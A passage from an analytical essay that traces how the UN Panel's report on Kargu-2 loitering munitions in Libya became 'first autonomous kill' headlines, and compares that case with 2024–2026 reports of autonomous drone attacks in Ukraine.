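STM's head, Özgür Güleryüz, rejected the claim in 2021. He told Nikkei Asia, according to The EurAsian Times, that an operator must press a button for the drone to attack and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. Autonomous technology was advancing fast, he said, "but we are not there yet". Al-Monitor's military sources similarly said that the drones flew to the target area by themselves and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

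İsmail Demir, the head of the SSB, also denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but he added that Turkish forces never attack a target they have not identified with complete certainty. Demir, the government's buyer, was suggesting that the technology was ready and that Turkey chose not to use it, whereas the manufacturer had suggested that it was not ready. They may have had different things in mind, since Güleryüz could have meant a machine reliable enough to trust with the decision.

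Demir also said that a human controlled the flight to the target, whereas Güleryüz and the military sources said that the drone could navigate by itself. Loose translation may explain some of this difference. All of them said that a person made the decision to attack, but they had an interest in saying so, and none produced a mission record or a video from Libya to support it.

Demir's assurance was about the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel did not specify whether Turkish or Libyan personnel had operated the Kargu-2s. If GNA-AF fighters operated them, Turkish rules about who gives the final order may not have applied.

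### Why witnesses could not settle it

If a HAF soldier had watched the whole attack, he could have reported that a small quadcopter arrived, hovered and dived at a truck, but not whether a person or the drone had chosen it. "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one," Arthur Holland Michel writes in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Kallenborn also told The Verge that the two can't be told apart by sight, because the difference lies in the programming.

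Wreckage with the right parts can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it won't normally show whether an operator approved the attack. The Panel could therefore have much stronger evidence for its findings on the embargo than for its claims about autonomy.

Dujardin adds that a witness would have needed equipment to intercept the drone's radio signals and knowledge of which frequencies to monitor. Even a perfect recording might not show whether the drone selected its own target. If the radio was silent during the dive, the operator may have approved the target a few seconds earlier and then lost the link. If the radio was active, the operator may only have been watching while the drone selected the target.

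An intact drone would help more, especially with its software settings and mission log. Holland Michel warns that even examining a weapon's insides won't always show what it can do. He also thinks an arms company's marketing claims about AI often deserve about as much belief as a malign actor's assurance that a human always controls its autonomous weapons.

He guesses that the Kargu-2s in Libya could probably pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not prioritize targets or apply the laws of war. He also points out that programming a drone for a mission is a form of human control. In his view, it is impossible to say whether the attack was autonomous warfare, partly because there is no agreement on where autonomous warfare begins. He expects the same difficulty with any future treaty on autonomous weapons, since inspectors would have to establish after an attack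 whether the weapon had acted autonomously.

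## How the 2020 claims reached the "first autonomous kill" stories

The UN report of 8 March 2021 attracted little attention for more than two months. In May, two writers wrote about its short passage on the Kargu-2. David Hambling, who had written the 2020 Forbes article, covered it in the British magazine New Scientist. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare and terrorism at the University of Maryland, covered it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

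UNIDIR credits the two of them with the first reports. Gizmodo Australia credited only New Scientist. DroneDJ's *Autonomous ‘killer drone’ hunted down human targets*, from 30 May, credited Aviation Week as well, so Trimble's story there may have been a third early report. General news outlets followed within days, and not all of them looked closely at the UN report. In the Voice of America story *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells*, from 7 June, Dettmer (2021) wrote that the UN experts had issued the report "last week", though it was three months old.

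### From "may have attacked" to "killed"

Both early articles had cautious headlines. Hambling's was "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time", and Kallenborn's was "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". In the opening of his article, quoted in a post on the forum Future Timeline, Kallenborn wrote that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would "likely" be the first known case of an AI-based weapon doing so. He thought the UN report "heavily implies" deaths, because autonomous weapons had contributed to the "significant casualties" among Haftar's crewed Pantsir air defence systems, but he added that the report was not explicit about this.

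Kallenborn had correctly seen that the "casualties" were Pantsirs, but "heavily implies" is still too strong, because remotely piloted Bayraktars may have destroyed them.

Several large outlets kept the "may" in their headlines, including Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (29 May 2021), The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, and The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (3 June 2021). The articles themselves were sometimes less careful. Axios opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and only then added "if confirmed". It also wrote that the UN experts "imply" soldiers had probably died. Kallenborn made the same inference, but without mention of the Pantsirs, readers could not see how weak it was.

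Other outlets dropped the doubt about whether the drone had acted alone. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reproduces a CNET headline from 1 June. The New York Post had already run the headline "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to". The Panel had written only about convoys and retreating troops, but the singular "target" suggests that it had described an attack on a particular person.

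Some of these stories also shortened the key sentence, in which the Panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" autonomous weapons had hunted down Haftar's forces. The CNET text on Slashdot drops the piloted drones from the middle of the quotation, so the forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems". MalaysiaNow (2021) made the same cut on 2 June without marking the gap in the quotation, although its source, an NPR story, had quoted the "or". A reader of the shortened sentence would reasonably conclude that autonomous weapons had carried out all the attacks.

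News stories then began to suggest that the drone had killed people. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* kept "may" but attributed the whole claim, including the killing, to "UN experts". bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) had a similar headline, but its text acknowledged that the Panel had not established whether the drone killed anyone or which mode it was in.

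*World in shock as “killer drone” hunts and kill on its own* (Lionel, 2021), published on the site Military Africa on 31 May, left out the doubt altogether. Lionel wrote that the Kargu-2 "hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers" as he tried to retreat, diving onto the "unsuspecting victim" and exploding. The Panel described no such soldier, and Lionel gave no other source for him. The scene reads like a description of how a Kargu works, with a victim added.

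NPR's story, by Joe Hernandez, appeared on public radio stations' websites under two headlines. The web address of Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) still contains what was presumably the earlier one, about a UN report that suggests Libya saw "the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone". The headline on that page and on WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) ends with "Was Used In Combat, U.N. Says". The new headline leaves out the killing, which the Panel had not reported, and the text below it notes that the UN report "does not say explicitly" that the weapon killed anyone. But "a mind of its own" still suggests that the drone chose its targets in Libya, which was just as uncertain.

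### The corrections

The most thorough correction at the time was The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, which James Vincent published on 3 June. Vincent pointed out that the UN report did not say outright that autonomous robots had killed people without human supervision. It was also unclear whether the drones had been out of contact with their operators during the attacks. But Vincent still made one of the mistakes that had fed the story. He wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties", although the phrase referred to the Pantsirs.

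He also reported the more basic objection that an autonomous attack in Libya would not have been news even if it had happened, since weapons like the Harpy had existed for decades. Vincent noted that a land mine is also a killer robot if the term covers any machine that targets combatants without human oversight. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations answered "Not really" when asked, in effect, whether Libya was a groundbreaking moment. She told The New York Times that loitering munitions were not new and that several manufacturers already claimed their weapons could act autonomously.

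Kallenborn replied, in the part of Vincent's article that Rešlová reprints, that a child walking down a street does not give off the radar signals that attract a Harpy, but software that recognises people in camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. He gave The New York Times the example of a drone mistaking a farmer with a rake for a soldier with a gun. This is a good answer to Franke because it explains why a Kargu that picked out people by itself would be a different kind of weapon from a Harpy, but it does not show whether any Kargu did so.

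World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* said the media attention may have seemed overblown to specialists, partly because the Panel had mentioned the drone to criticise Turkey for sending weapons to Libya at all. As an example of the coverage, it quoted the Axios headline as "The Age of Killer Robots Has Already Begun", but the headline on the Axios page has "may have" instead of "has". Axios could have changed the headline later, but its article includes the qualifier "if confirmed", which makes a misquotation more likely.

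### What Kallenborn claimed

Kallenborn, whom many outlets quoted, was more careful than bne IntelliNews, which presented the possible "historic and chilling first" as his "disturbing conclusion". He told The New York Times that the drone had clearly been in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether anyone had let it select its own targets or whether it had harmed anyone while doing so. He repeated his view that the UN report "heavily implies, but does not state" that it had.

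In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". For him, the only real question was whether an operator had decided to use the Kargu-2's autonomous mode against humans.

Even "we know" is slightly too strong, since Bode and Watts concluded only that the drone may have this ability. But Kallenborn was right to separate the capability from its use, a distinction missing from much of the coverage.

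Four years later, in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) called for investigators to use methods from drone forensics after an attack to check whether a weapon had acted autonomously. The photograph at the top of the article shows a Kargu.

### How much came from Forbes

Hambling wrote both the Forbes article and one of the first reports of 2021, which is the best-documented link between the 2020 claims and the 2021 stories. His earlier reporting on the Kargu-2 plausibly helped him notice it in two paragraphs of a 548-page document about sanctions, but this is only a guess. Kallenborn wrote about the same paragraphs in the same month, so the story would probably have come out without Hambling. Kallenborn was also the one whom Axios, NPR, The Independent, bne IntelliNews and The New York Times all quoted.

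Direct citations of the Forbes article are harder to find. One is in *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, which credits New Scientist with bringing the UN report to light. The item states that Turkey's military had bought at least 500 of the drones "for use in its border conflict with Syria". The next sentence says that STM was negotiating sales to three other countries, "according to Forbes". That attribution may also cover the 500 drones. If it does, the newsletter misreported Forbes, judging by Turkish Minute's summary, in which Forbes reported that the army was using earlier, small batches on the Syrian border, not that it had bought the 500 for that purpose.

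The same item says, without citing a source, that the drones have "face-recognition algorithms". The Axios, NPR, New York Times and Independent stories did not mention Forbes, the 500 drones or facial recognition.

Readers could also find the Forbes article through the online encyclopedia entry on the Kargu. The entry cites the article for the claim about facial recognition, including the suggestion that the drone can seek out specific individuals. It also cites Forbes for the export talks and for the idea that Kargu swarms are too numerous for advanced air defences to stop, but it cites Anadolu for the 500 drones. The entry now includes the 2021 claims too, describing the Libyan attack as one that the drone carried out "without command". It is unknown whether any reporter used the page in 2021.

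Similar claims need not have come from Forbes, however, because STM had been making them widely. Al-Monitor and The Independent both attributed the swarm of up to 20 drones to STM. Kallenborn had written that the Kargu had "swarming capabilities in development to allow 20 drones to work together". The Independent, which quotes his article elsewhere in its story, uses almost the same phrase without "in development". It probably took the phrase from him and, in shortening it, turned a planned feature into an existing one. Forbes's headline had given the same impression a year earlier, but the two outlets could easily have arrived at the same exaggeration separately.

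Reason's *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech* has the most Forbes-like headline of the 2021 stories, but its facial recognition claim came from a 2019 Hürriyet interview with STM's head, Murat İkinci. The article names the interview as its source and repeats its figure of "less than 70 kilograms" for the drone's weight, an odd mistake that two writers are unlikely to make independently. Forbes gave the weight as about 15 pounds, and described a swarm of 20 drones where Reason has 30.

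It is less clear where Biometric Update got its statement that the Kargu-2 in Libya had "apparently facial recognition". The source could have been Forbes, Hürriyet or any of the sites that had repeated either one. The account was not careful, since it dated the prime minister's order to April 2019, almost a year too early, and described the drone as carrying loitering munitions when it is one itself.

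The claim that made the story famous, that a drone had attacked people by itself, came from the UN report, not Forbes. The 2020 article supplied, at most, background details for some of the later stories, and most of those details were available elsewhere.

### A second "first" in 2026

In June 2026 New Scientist published another story about a first for autonomous drones, this time without "may" in the headline. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about the article, repeats its headline and dates it to 10 June. The details below come from other outlets' accounts of the article.

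The claim rests on an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten of the company's quadcopters took part in a test near Bakhmut in 2024. They flew to the front line, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "There is no connection to the drone at all", and there was no video either. People later flew piloted drones over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The company has not repeated the test.

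This is much better evidence about who chose the targets than anything from Libya. A named person from the company that made the drones described how they were set up, and if they really had no link, nobody could have approved each attack. The Panel had written only that the weapons in Libya did not need a link.

The evidence for the deaths is weaker. Nobody watched the attack, because there was no video, so the claim that the drones killed the soldiers is inferred from bodies found later, in a place where soldiers were dying from many other causes. The claim also depends on one man who sells drones. It is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) ("Ukraine carried out a test in which fully autonomous drones destroyed Russian soldiers"),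 which follows a report in Ars Technica. The article also cites a Ukrainian commander who said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions.

The headlines varied much as they had in 2021. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) used "soll", which marks a claim the writer does not vouch for, and attributed the claim to a weapons manufacturer. Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, but added "if true". The only person who had confirmed the claim was the one who made it, but Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, on the site Futurism, included no such caveat.

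The better-supported case in Ukraine in 2024 is not evidence about what happened in Libya in 2020. Taken literally, a "first" killing of soldiers by autonomous drones in 2024 would mean that no Kargu-2 had done so in 2020, but "first" in a headline usually means the first that anyone has reported with some confidence. New Scientist's two headlines are compatible, since the 2021 headline was about a possible attack and the 2026 headline was about deaths. The 2026 headline does conflict with the many stories that had turned the possible attack in Libya into a killing, a version some writers were still repeating shortly before. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) called Libya the first known case of killer robots "being sent out to track, target, and kill human beings", and described the targets as people suspected of working with Haftar's militia, whereas the Panel had written about retreating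 troops.

In a more recent case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes"; Tu.no, 2026), which relays a New York Times report, says that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer. Since the drone crashed on its way to the petrol station, it probably had not selected the three people it killed. Still, investigators had its wreckage to examine, whereas nobody has published a comparable examination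 of a Kargu-2 from Libya.
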